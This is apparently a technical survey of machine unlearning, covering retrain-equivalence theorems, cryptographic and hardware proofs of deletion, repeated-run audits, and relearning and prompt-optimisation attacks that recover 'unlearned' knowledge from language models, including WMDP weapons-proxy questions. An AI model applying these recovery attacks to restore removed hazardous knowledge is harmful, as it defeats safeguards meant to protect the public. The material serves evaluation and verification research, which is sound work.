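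The theorem also requires the models to make different predictions on the forget set at the start. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) study models with enough weights to fit every training example exactly. At an exact fit, the gradient of the loss on each example is zero. They prove that if an unlearning method combines these gradients, from the forget set or the retain set, only the random noise it includes, if any, changes the weights. Ascent would not increase the difference between two such models, because it would change neither, and both would keep everything they had learned from the forget set. The penalty in the theorem prevents an exact fit.

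In a linear model, the gradient of any loss on an example points along that example's input. A method that only adds or subtracts gradients on the forget set, such as NPO, therefore can't change the weights in directions orthogonal to the forget inputs, whatever its step size or stopping rule. If two models have the same target weights but differ from each other in those directions, the method can't bring both to the target. This doesn't hold exactly in deep networks, because the direction of an example's gradient changes as the weights change, so the evidence for deep networks comes from experiments.

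### Sixty unlearned language models

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen base models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: general instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. They came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. Leaving out the refusals therefore gives the same training sequence in all four cases, so each model has only one retraining target.

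They then unlearned the refusals from all 20 models with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the model's earlier state. Their forget score is the fall in the average log-likelihood of the standard refusal and 20 similar phrases. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.2-1B, the score was 7.893 when the refusals had come first in training, which means they became roughly 2,700 times less likely. When the refusals had come last, the score was 0.178, or about 1.2 times less likely.

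Unlearning also damaged other abilities to different degrees. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% between orders. This variation was especially large for the 13-billion-weight Llama and the 14-billion-weight Qwen.

In all but one combination of model and method, models forgot most slowly when unlearning came immediately after they learned the forget set, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. The exception was SimNPO on the smallest Qwen model, and even there the model that had learned the refusals last forgot less than average. Models that forgot slowly often suffered less damage elsewhere, but with a high learning rate, the small Qwen model that forgot most slowly also suffered the most damage.

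One possible explanation is that a model fits its most recent data most firmly, because later stages have not yet disturbed it and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a stage. The calculation with $w = 3$ and $w = 2$ shows how a firmer fit could slow ascent. But this explanation is incomplete, because some pairs of Llama models began unlearning with almost identical predictions on both the forget set and the retained prompts but still diverged.

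The forget score doesn't measure distance from the retrained model, so a score of 7.893 could mean that the model forgot far more than retraining would have removed. But the experiment does show that the result of a local method depends heavily on something the method does not use. An auditor who confirms that the developer ran gradient ascent on the right documents, with the right settings, would still not know which of these results to expect.

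Because of the cost, Yu and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds only for the smaller models. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, four seeds gave very similar results over the first few steps and increasingly different ones later. The early divergence between orders is therefore more reliable evidence than the later divergence, some of which may be due to chance.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether forgetting extends to paraphrases. They taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded compliant answers and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders, and then used gradient ascent on one of the compliant wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording became unlikely. A verifier who tested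 only that wording could easily miss this difference.

### What the forget set leaves out

Training in stages makes the problem worse, but forget-set gradients lack necessary information even when a model learns all its data at once. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive exactly what retraining changes in linear regression:

$$w_{\text{retrained}} - w_{\text{original}} = \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}X^\top e$$

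Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $X$ again holds the forget inputs, and $e$ lists the original model's errors on them. Gradient ascent starts in the direction $X^\top e$. Retraining multiplies that direction by $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss on the retain set, and nobody can compute $H^{-1}$ from the forget set alone.

For example, suppose the retained inputs are (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), the forget input is (1,0), and the original model's prediction for the forget example is 0.3 too high. With no penalty on the weights, the formula gives a weight change of (0.2, −0.1). Gradient ascent raises only the first weight, whereas retraining also lowers the second to compensate on the retained input (1,1), whose prediction depends on both.

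A low-dimensional summary of the model's behaviour, such as its loss on the forgotten data, hides such errors. Zhao and colleagues used several methods to make a small network forget one class of MNIST digits, and matched the resulting models' loss on those digits to that of a retrained model. The models' outputs still differed greatly from one another and from those of the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues extend their formulas to neural networks by treating the network as approximately linear near the retrained weights, so the formulas are less reliable when unlearning moves the weights far.

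*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* examines the same shortage using different datasets that produce the same model, whereas Yu and colleagues get two models from the same data. Suppose a program labels numbers as "high" and sets its threshold at the smallest example with that label. The high examples are 5, 6 and 9 in one dataset and 5, 8 and 9 in another, so both give a threshold of 5. Deleting 5 should raise the threshold to 6 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A method that receives only the old threshold and the number 5 has the same inputs in both cases, so it can't return the right answer in both.

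Some models do keep enough information to reproduce retraining. If a model is the average of three labels and equals 2, anyone who knows there were three labels can delete a label of 3 by computing (3 × 2 − 3)/2 = 1.5. The paper's impossibility result therefore depends on the training algorithm, and it would not apply to an algorithm that stored its whole dataset in the model.

The paper also calculates how much information a model must store. For thresholds on a scale of $N$ points learned from $n$ examples, it constructs data for which ordinary training keeps $\log(N/n)$ bits. Nearly exact unlearning of any set of up to $m$ examples, where $m$ is at most half of $n$, requires about $m$ times as much. With a million points, a thousand examples and up to 100 deletions, that is about 1,000 bits instead of 10.

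Large neural networks memorize a good deal of their training data. It is an open question whether an unlearning method could use the memorized data to work out the retrained model, and the paper's bounds don't rule it out.

### Adding retained data or training history

Yu and colleagues show that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: independence from the training order, retrain equivalence, and exclusive use of forget-set gradients. Their result does not cover methods that use the retain set, change the original training to prepare for deletions, or carry a certificate.

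Using the retain set removes the theorem's obstacle but doesn't guarantee that a method reproduces retraining. Many methods minimise the loss on the retain set minus $\rho$ times the loss on the forget set. Zhao and colleagues note that $\rho = 0$ is retraining and that any positive $\rho$ overshoots it. In the example with three retained inputs, the retrained model's prediction for the forget example is 0.5 too high. The prediction exceeds the retrained model's by 0.25 when $\rho = 0.5$ and by 1 when $\rho = 1$, and it grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1.5.

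The forget and retain sets also tend to be related. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) notes that when the forget set is a random sample, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on new test data. Forcing performance on the forget set below that level therefore harms performance on test data too. The paper finds that in logistic regression, such correlations cause ascent on the forget set combined with descent on the retain set to move the model progressively further from the retrained one.

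In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) find that in linear regression, gradient ascent on one deleted example raises the squared error on a retained example, relative to retraining, roughly in proportion to the square of the overlap between their inputs. They saw a similar pattern when they used ascent to delete the nines from an MNIST model, where the digits that the model represented most like nines lost the most accuracy.

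Fine-tuning on the retain set repairs only part of this. Dolgova and Stich analyse a method that assigns random labels to the forget set while training on all the retained data. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the method can match retraining on every retained example and still be wrong on new inputs that resemble the forgotten ones. The random labels cause this error, because a retrained model would not guess at random on those inputs. Replacing them with the predictions of a small network trained on similar retained examples brought an image classifier substantially closer to a retrained one.

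Measurements in *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) fit this account. The paper compares the direction in which unlearning changed a model with the direction in which retraining did, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). SCRUB scored 0.925 on the forget set but −0.280 on the retain set. The retain-set standard is noisy, since a separate retraining run scored only 0.543, but three of the five unlearning methods, including SCRUB, scored below zero there.

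A developer could instead use the training history. In *Form and Function*, Stewart (2026) studied simple models whose optimizer keeps a short memory of recent steps. Replaying the last stretch of training without the deleted examples exactly recovered the right state if those examples were recent. For randomly chosen examples, which were mostly older, a replay of the same length did no better at first than doing nothing, and only a replay five times as long came close. Recent data was the easiest to remove here, whereas Yu and colleagues found it the slowest to forget. The results differ because replay starts from an earlier point in training, while a local method has to work backwards from the final weights.

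However, old checkpoints do not help every method. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) applied standard methods to an earlier checkpoint of Llama-3.2-1B and added the resulting change to the final model. This typically worked worse than applying them directly to the final model, although the paper's own method, designed around checkpoints, outperformed the standard methods.

Some of the training history may be recoverable from the final model. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model in six stages and found that its average internal activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training. A developer without records might use this to estimate when the model learned the forget set. This estimate would supply the order that local methods ignore, but not the retained data's curvature, which retraining also depends on.

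### Whether to keep the target

Yu and colleagues conclude that researchers should rethink the definition of unlearning when training histories are hard to obtain. Yoon and colleagues, who use the term only for methods whose results are close to those of retraining, would keep the definition. On their view, Yu's theorem is a reason to stop calling local methods unlearning rather than to lower the standard.

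*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) uses a different standard. It counts unlearning as successful if the updates escape from the neighbourhood of the original weights, and as failed otherwise. In the two-weight example, both models escape, but after 30 steps both are far from the retrained target.

Those two models missed the target by forgetting too much, which is also a failure of what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Yu's theorem doesn't distinguish this failure from retaining knowledge that the model should have lost. Similar behaviour doesn't show whether the knowledge remains either, as Lee and colleagues found with their imitator model. A verifier has to try to recover the knowledge to find out whether it is still recoverable.

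## Verifying the unlearning procedure: training proofs and repeated-run audits

If unlearning is a property of an algorithm, an auditor must verify that the owner ran the stated algorithm and that it works. Cryptographic proofs can show that the owner ran it. An auditor can test whether it works by running it many times on known data and looking for traces of what it should have removed.

### Proving that retraining took place

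A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A model's owner can use one to prove that the weights came from running a particular training program without the forget set, while keeping the weights and the data secret.

The proof refers to secret values through commitments. A commitment is a short string that works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the data from it, but whoever made it can't later claim that it held different data. *zkUnlearner* uses commitments to prove exact unlearning when several people contribute data to one model:

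1. The contributors' records go under commitment before training starts.
2. A contributor who wants records deleted tells the trainer privately which ones. The trainer gives every record a bit, 0 for deleted and 1 for retained, and publishes a commitment to the bits. The contributor checks this commitment and signs it.
3. The trainer retrains the model, multiplying each record's part of the gradient by its bit.
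4. The trainer publishes a commitment to the new weights, with a proof that every update followed the training rule on the committed records and bits.

In the one-weight model from earlier, which predicts $wx$, the masked gradient is

$$\frac{2}{\sum_i b_i}\sum_i b_i\,x_i\,(w x_i - y_i)$$

where $b_i$ is the bit for example $i$. Giving (1,1), (1,2) and (1,3) the bits 1, 1 and 0 makes the gradient −3 at $w = 0$. With a step size of 0.25 the weight moves to 0.75, exactly as in honest retraining. The example (1,3) is still in the committed dataset, but it contributes nothing. When more deletion requests arrive, the trainer must combine the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 never turns back into a 1.

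To produce the proof, the trainer writes the calculation as a circuit of additions and multiplications, then shows that it knows values that satisfy every part of the circuit and match the commitments. Only the bits change between deletions, so the same circuit works for all of them. In the earlier system of Eisenhofer and colleagues, the server keeps one list of fingerprints for training records and another for deleted records. It proves a deletion by showing that the record is on the deleted list. According to *zkUnlearner*, this approach needs a new circuit for each deletion and lets everyone see how many records have been deleted.

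A proof of this kind is harder to forge than a training log. The circuit works with whole numbers, so repeating an honest computation gives exactly the same result, and the verifier needs no tolerance for reproduction error. Each step also starts from the weights that the previous step produced, not from a recorded checkpoint, so any mismatch a forger introduces carries into later steps. For the substitute batches described earlier, whose labels average 1.9 instead of 2, a proof would cover only the weight they produce, 1.6625, and not the recorded 1.75.

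### Who chooses the batches

A trainer that computes every update correctly might still pick batches of retained data that push the new model towards the old one. *zkUnlearner* removes that choice by making the trainer draw each batch with a verifiable random function, which turns a secret key and an input into a random-looking number and a proof that the number was computed correctly. With 256 examples, one deletion and batches of 10, a trainer free to choose its batches has about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ options at every step. Under the random draw, it gets 26 batches per pass through the data and can't reject any of them.

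The paper proves that this makes forging less likely to succeed but doesn't calculate how likely it remains. The protection also depends on fixing the key and the inputs before the trainer can see the batches they produce. Otherwise, the trainer could try thousands of keys and keep the one that gave the most convenient batches.

Choosing batches at random does not keep out duplicates of the deleted example. If the training data contains a republished copy of the article about the shopkeeper's bankruptcy, honest random draws will include the copy. *zkUnlearner* therefore has the trainer prove, for each example in a batch, whether its gradient is within a set distance of the deleted example's gradient, and flags the examples that are.

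This check is likely to produce many false positives, because examples that a model handles confidently have gradients close to zero and would look like copies of one another. The paper also does not specify what to do with flagged examples. They may belong to someone who never asked for a deletion, and a malicious contributor could use the rule to get other people's legitimate data removed from the model.

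### What the proofs cost

Proving that a computation was done correctly takes far more work than doing it, and published systems have handled only small models or short computations. *zkDL* (2023) is a proof system built for neural network training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cites another group's figures for a proof of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) prove that an edit to a trained model was done correctly, instead of proving a retraining run.

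| Source of the figures | What the proof covers | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkUnlearner* | One retraining step on 50 examples | 4 inputs, 4 hidden units, 4 outputs | 0.94 s to prove, 0.2 s to verify, 192 bytes |
| *zkDL* | One training step on 64 examples | 8 layers, 10 million weights | Under 1 s to prove |
| *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* | One pass over 262,144 examples | Logistic regression, 1,024 inputs | 72 s to train and prove, 350 MB |
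| Maheri and colleagues | One edit, no retraining | Vision transformer (an image network) | About 2 hours to prove, 400 MB |

The proving time in the first row grows in proportion to the number of steps. Twenty passes through 60,000 examples make 24,000 steps, which would take more than six hours to prove for a network with about 40 weights. The masking adds only 0.17% to the size of the network's circuit and 1.6% for linear regression. Nearly all of the computation goes into proving the training, so a trainer could in principle add the bits to a faster proof system.

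*zkDL* is much faster for its size because it uses the layered structure of neural networks and runs on graphics processors, although *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) puts its proving time at tens of seconds. Proving every step separately also makes the whole proof grow with the length of training. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes a system called Kaizen that avoids this growth. Each new proof covers the current step and shows that a valid proof exists for the previous one, so the verifier needs only the last proof. The published test of Kaizen covered one step, on 16 images, for an image network with 10 million weights.

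The training proofs described here cover networks of at most 10 million weights. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, is at least 100 times larger, and training it takes far more steps on much bigger batches.

Maheri and colleagues avoid this problem by not retraining. In their setting, a customer's phone has adapted a company's model to the customer's private data, and the company wants proof that the phone has carried out a deletion. The company sends a list of the weights most closely tied to the forget set. The phone sets those weights to zero and adjusts others by a fixed formula to preserve what the model learned from the customer. The procedure uses no batches, so a forger has nothing to choose. They report that the proof is more than ten million times faster than verification by retraining.

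### Replaying the run, or trusting the chip

An auditor who is allowed to see the data can repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* aims to control the hardware differences that cause reproduction error, so that a third party can replay a run. In its comparison, training took 11 seconds, the audit took 13.5 seconds, and storage took 18 MB. The paper estimates that one rival protocol would need about 10,000 times as much data and 40 times as much time. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this approach requires the owner to show the auditor its training data and everyone else to trust the auditor.

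Trusted hardware removes the need for a computationally heavy proof or an outside auditor. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) uses Intel's SGX, a feature of some processors that isolates a region of memory, called an enclave, from the rest of the machine. The processor signs a summary of the code and data in the enclave, and a remote user checks the signature through Intel's attestation service. The user then knows that the expected program ran. The program runs at close to normal speed.

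However, the user must trust Intel and the enclave's defences, and the model's owner still controls the machine that runs the enclave. For example, the owner could restart the enclave from a copy saved before the deletion. *Proof of Unlearning* includes protections against this "rollback" attack. Forging is a separate problem, because an enclave will train on whatever batches the owner supplies. *zkUnlearner* observes that neither trusted hardware nor the earlier cryptographic proofs addressed forging.

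### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that the forget set is absent covers only the listed records, so the same information could remain in other records. Eisenhofer and colleagues attach a unique identifier to each record, so a dishonest server can delete a record, add it again under an invented user's name, and still produce a proof that passes. They suggest that a public log of all additions could expose exact copies, but an honest user might hold the same record, and they leave the problem out of scope. Paraphrases are even harder to detect, because comparing fingerprints would not connect the newspaper article about the bankruptcy with the entry in the insolvency register.

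A training proof can also miss what happens before or after the training it covers. Suppose the owner of the one-weight model starts retraining from the old weight of 1.75 instead of 0. One correct step on (1,1) and (1,2) gives 1.625, where a fresh start gives 0.75. Every update is valid, but the starting weight still carries the influence of (1,3). The proof therefore has to cover the initial weights, and Eisenhofer and colleagues include initialization among the functions that the parties must agree on. They also require a proof for every later update, because a server could otherwise add the deleted record back later. Even then, the owner could serve a different model from the one proved, unless users can check that the answers they receive come from the committed weights.

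Thudi and colleagues recommended verifiable computation but cautioned that it also needs controls on where the data comes from, which they left to future work. They doubted that ordinary users would have the resources to verify a training run and suggested that a trusted regulator might do it for them.

A proof can also be complete and correct while the procedure unlearns badly. Eisenhofer and colleagues built proofs for retraining and for two approximate methods. One of these, amnesiac unlearning, subtracts the updates that came directly from the deleted data. Suppose the one-weight model trains on (1,3) and then on (1,1), one example at a time. The weight goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 1.25. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the first update and leaves −0.25, but training on (1,1) alone gives 0.5. The results differ because the first update changed the second, and the subtraction doesn't undo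 that change. A proof would confirm only that the owner did the subtraction correctly.

The proof in *ZK-APEX* likewise verifies the edit made on the phone but not the edit's effect. Maheri and colleagues define success as making predictions close to those of a model retrained without the forget set and then adapted to the customer. They use that reference model only for research tests. Nobody can build it in deployment, because neither the company nor the phone has the other's data.

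### Guessing what the model was trained on

Whether a procedure removes the influence of data is a matter for experiment. The audit that Sarmasarkar and colleagues published in July 2026 tests an algorithm by checking whether anyone can tell what it was asked to forget:

1. Set aside some batches of data as candidates. Choose half of them at random and train a model on those together with the retain set.
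2. Run the unlearning algorithm on the chosen half.
3. Give the resulting model to a guesser, who names some candidates as included and an equal number as excluded, and may abstain on the others.
4. Count the correct guesses, and repeat with a new random choice.

If the algorithm works perfectly, the final model does not depend on which candidates were included, and the guesser is right half the time. A guesser who does reliably better has found a trace of the deleted data.

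The guesser first does practice runs in which it knows the answers. For each candidate example, it records the unlearned model's confidence in the correct label when the example was included and when it was not, and fits a bell curve to each set of scores. In a real run, it checks which curve better fits the observed confidence. It knows the algorithms, the initial weights and the order of the data, but not the random noise that a certified method adds.

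The success rate translates into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, the number that limits how far the unlearned models may differ from the reference models. The simplest case has two candidate batches, of which one was included. If a certificate holds with $\delta = 0$, the probabilities of any outcome in the two cases are each within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the reference, and so within $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other. A guesser's success rate $p$ can then be at most $e^{2\varepsilon}/(e^{2\varepsilon}+1)$, which rearranges to

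$$\varepsilon \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a guesser is right 90% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.1. The auditor sees only a limited number of runs, so the bound they can support is weaker. Ten correct guesses out of ten support a bound of 0.53 at 95% confidence, because a guesser with a true success rate of 74% would get all ten right about one time in 20.

The bound can go much higher with more candidates. Six batches can be split into halves in 20 ways, while the number of ways to split 4,500 single examples into halves has 1,353 digits. When $\varepsilon$ is small, it is almost impossible for a guesser to do better than chance across thousands of candidates at once.

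### Results on photographs and plays

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested heuristic methods, which have no valid guarantee for the models in question, on a small image network trained on CIFAR-100. Each of the 4,500 candidates was a single photograph. In one version of the test, the candidates were a random sample of the data, and in the other they came from largely different categories than the retain set. The table gives the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$.

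| Unlearning method | Random photographs | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Update based on the loss's curvature | 142.5 | 10 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 |
| Training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 |
| Alternating ascent and ordinary training | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 |

Two certified methods did far better. The noisy fine-tuning method from Koloskova's group gave bounds of about zero at every setting, and rewind-to-delete gave small bounds.

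The curvature-based method's certificate relies on a proof that assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. Its bound of 142.5 was the highest of all. An auditor who only confirmed that the owner ran a "certified" algorithm would have missed this.

The guesser made 3,000 guesses in each run, and by the audit's formula it reaches a bound of 80 by getting about 66% of them right. Those are odds of roughly two to one for any one photograph, so a bound of 80 doesn't mean that the model reveals much about each one. The bound is large ($e^{80}$ has 35 digits) because it adds up thousands of weak clues. Adding them up is legitimate, since the certificate is supposed to cover the whole forget set at once.

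Even so, the audit detected what simpler tests could easily miss. After training on only the retain set, the network correctly classified 59% of the random forgotten photographs and 53% of new ones. A verifier comparing those two figures might well have accepted the deletion.

The bounds were smaller on text, and all those above 50 came from CIFAR-100. The text model was a network of 825,220 weights that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and the forget set was the lines of 33 roles. The audit covered only heuristic methods on this model. Training on the retain set gave a bound of 16, the curvature-based update gave 4.2, and gradient ascent gave 0.17. Alternating ascent with ordinary training gave bounds from 0.17 to 14, which were smaller when the ascent was stronger and lasted longer.

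### How much a low bound is worth

The contrast between the certified and heuristic methods comes partly from the audit's setup. For noisy fine-tuning, the candidates were six batches of 750 photographs rather than 4,500 single ones. With six batches, even perfect guessing in all 100 runs could not have supported a bound above about 4. Sarmasarkar and colleagues had good reason to use large batches, which give the guesser its best chance because the added noise hides single examples so well. But when they audited gradient ascent, the highest bound fell from 90 with single photographs to 1.29 with batches of 500. The gap between the two kinds of method is probably real, but it is much narrower under similar settings than in the headline figures.

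This sensitivity also allows owners to mislead. Xue and colleagues warn that providers may present only the verification results that favour them. An owner who ran this audit with large batches could report a good result for a method that fails badly on single examples. A regulator would need to choose the settings in advance.

Rewind-to-delete passed under unusual conditions. To stay within the method's guarantee without adding too much noise, the auditors trained on all the data at every step and kept the run short. The resulting model was right about 4% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 categories, so it had learned little that it could forget.

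An audit of this kind can refute a claimed value of $\varepsilon$ but can't confirm one. A low bound may mean that the data is gone or that the guesser was too weak. For noisy fine-tuning, the bound was zero after the first noisy step, long before the certificate applied. It was also zero when the target was $\varepsilon = 100{,}000$, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. In two simple convex problems, where the theory is better understood, methods certified at $\varepsilon = 5$ gave bounds of only about 0.3 and 1.5, using as many as 200,000 test points. Gradient ascent on Shakespeare had a bound of 0.17, even though it has no certificate.

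The refutations are also limited because the theorem covers only certificates with $\delta = 0$, while practical certificates allow a small $\delta$ for rare failures. With thousands of candidates, the version of the theorem that includes $\delta$ is useless even at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. This probably matters little for the large bounds. The mean and the median across runs gave similar results, so the guesser's success did not come from a few rare failures.

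The computation required is harder to get around. Each heuristic method took 50 practice runs for the guesser and 10 test runs, and every run meant training a model and then unlearning from it. Noisy fine-tuning took 50 practice runs for each of the 20 possible halves, bringing its total to 1,100 runs. This is impractical for a large model, so an auditor would have to test the algorithm on a smaller one and assume that the result carries over. The results for the curvature-based method show that this assumption is risky. The audit also evaluates an algorithm rather than the particular weights that an owner hands over, so the auditor would still need a proof or a replay showing that the owner produced those weights with the algorithm that passed.

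### Inspections and fines

Since auditors can't test everything, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Governing AI Forgetting* to study how many inspections a regulator should make. In their model, the owner chooses $\varepsilon$ and the regulator chooses the number of inspections, $k$. A higher $\varepsilon$ preserves more accuracy but raises the risk of a fine. A single failed inspection counts as non-compliance, so the chance of catching the owner is about $1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}$, or 95% for three inspections at $\varepsilon = 1$. More inspections and higher fines both improve compliance, with diminishing returns. If fines are high and deletion requests are already numerous, the regulator should inspect less as requests increase, because owners respond to the extra deletions by unlearning less thoroughly, which makes them easier to catch. Announcing the number of inspections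 in advance always leaves the regulator better off on a measure that combines fines, costs and compliance, but it can lead to weaker unlearning. These conclusions depend on the optimistic assumptions that inspections are independent and that each one uses the most powerful test mathematically possible. Lin and colleagues also calibrated the model on a simple classifier trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits. Real tests are much weaker than the model assumes. An owner with an $\varepsilon$ of 5 would almost certainly fail a single inspection in the model, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues needed thousands of runs to establish even a fraction of that value in problems chosen for their simplicity.

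## Testing one model's weights for recoverable knowledge

Repeated-run audits evaluate an algorithm on data the auditor chose. A verifier who has one finished model can't run such an audit or determine the training history from the weights. But the verifier can test the claim about the model's contents by attacking the model and seeing how much of the forgotten knowledge comes back.

### A standard that names its attacks

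Removal means that the knowledge is no easier to recover than from a reference model. To make this testable, a standard has to state which attacks count:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_B} K\big(a(w_u)\big)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_B} K\big(a(w_r)\big)+\gamma$$

Here $w_u$ is the unlearned model's weights and $w_r$ the reference model's. $\mathcal{A}_B$ is the set of attacks that the standard covers, such as prompting or relearning, each with a budget $B$ of data, training steps and computing time. $a(w)$ is the result of applying attack $a$ to weights $w$, and $K$ measures how much of the forgotten knowledge appears in the result, for example as the share of test questions answered correctly. The tolerance $\gamma$ allows for chance differences. If the unlearned model answers 60% of the questions correctly under the best attack, the reference model answers 35%, and the tolerance is 5 points,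 the unlearned model fails by 20 points.

Each side of the comparison uses whichever attack works best on that model, because a real attacker would adapt to the target. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) makes a similar comparison with image classifiers. It slightly alters the forgotten images and expresses the remaining knowledge as a ratio between the unlearned model and a retrained one.

Testers still have to specify the attacker's access and budget. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) assumes an attacker who can download the unlearned weights but has no earlier checkpoints, and who can use at most 400 samples and 150 relearning steps. A model that passes under this budget might fail against an attacker with ten times as much data.

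Guessable questions can also inflate the measure $K$. Many experiments use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868.

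### Why the test needs held-out facts

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on the statement that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and the model then gives that date. The date may have remained in the weights after unlearning, or the model may have learned it from the fine-tuning. The number of training steps it needed can distinguish these cases only if the verifier knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

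Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test around this problem:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Ask about the remaining fifth.

The fine-tuning data contains no information about the held-out facts, so any that return must already have been in the weights. Training on some hidden facts can bring back others because an unlearning method often suppresses them all in the same way, so undoing the suppression for one fact tends to undo it for the rest.

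Deeb and Roger also define removal as complete when the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ is zero, where $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. This means that if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would have had the same distribution. Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a substitute.

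They mainly tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. One unlearning method combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text, another trained the model on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, pushed the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's held-out accuracy after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, this rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, the attack recovered much of the unlearned material.

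Deeb and Roger got different results for invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. As a control, they ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best held-out score was 31.2%. If the original model answered almost every question correctly, that score corresponds to a recovery rate of about 32%. So gradient ascent with retained data may have come close to the reference model here, at least against this attack. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is superficial and easier to reverse, and they recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining.

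They also checked that the attack works when the knowledge is certainly present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. The unlearning could not have changed the information stored in the first half, yet accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%. The attack brought it back to 83%.

Attacks that use other kinds of data can mislead verifiers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on a few hundred questions about some of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed and had not been trained on any information about the others, but its accuracy on questions about them rose significantly. A verifier who ran this attack on an unlearned model might wrongly conclude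 that the knowledge had survived.

Prompts can carry information too. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens to place before every question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 bits needed to specify the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions. To test whether such a string could supply answers the model didn't know, they overfitted a copy of a small Llama model to the test questions and optimised a string on that copy. Placing the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

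Reteaching can't explain every recovery, however. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on just five retained examples raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples are very unlikely to have contained the answers to the roughly 400 additional questions the model then answered correctly.

### Later results with held-out facts

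More recent methods do better on this test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* used the same design on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, with the same kind of four-to-one split. The table gives percent accuracy on the forgotten questions.

| Questions | Original model | Method | After unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6 | RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
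| | | Newer method | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0 | RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| | | Newer method | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| | | Newer method | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The newer method also did less damage. It lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by at most 1.3 points, while RMU lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

The paper traces RMU's weakness to the directions in which it changes the model's activations. A few directions account for most of the variation in those activations. Common unlearning methods mostly change the model along these directions, and relearning quickly reverses such changes. In a simplified linear analysis, the share of a change that relearning undoes is about

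$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack is long enough to undo 95% of a change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack undoes only 3%. The newer method therefore removes the high-variance directions before it computes its loss, which forces the change into the others.

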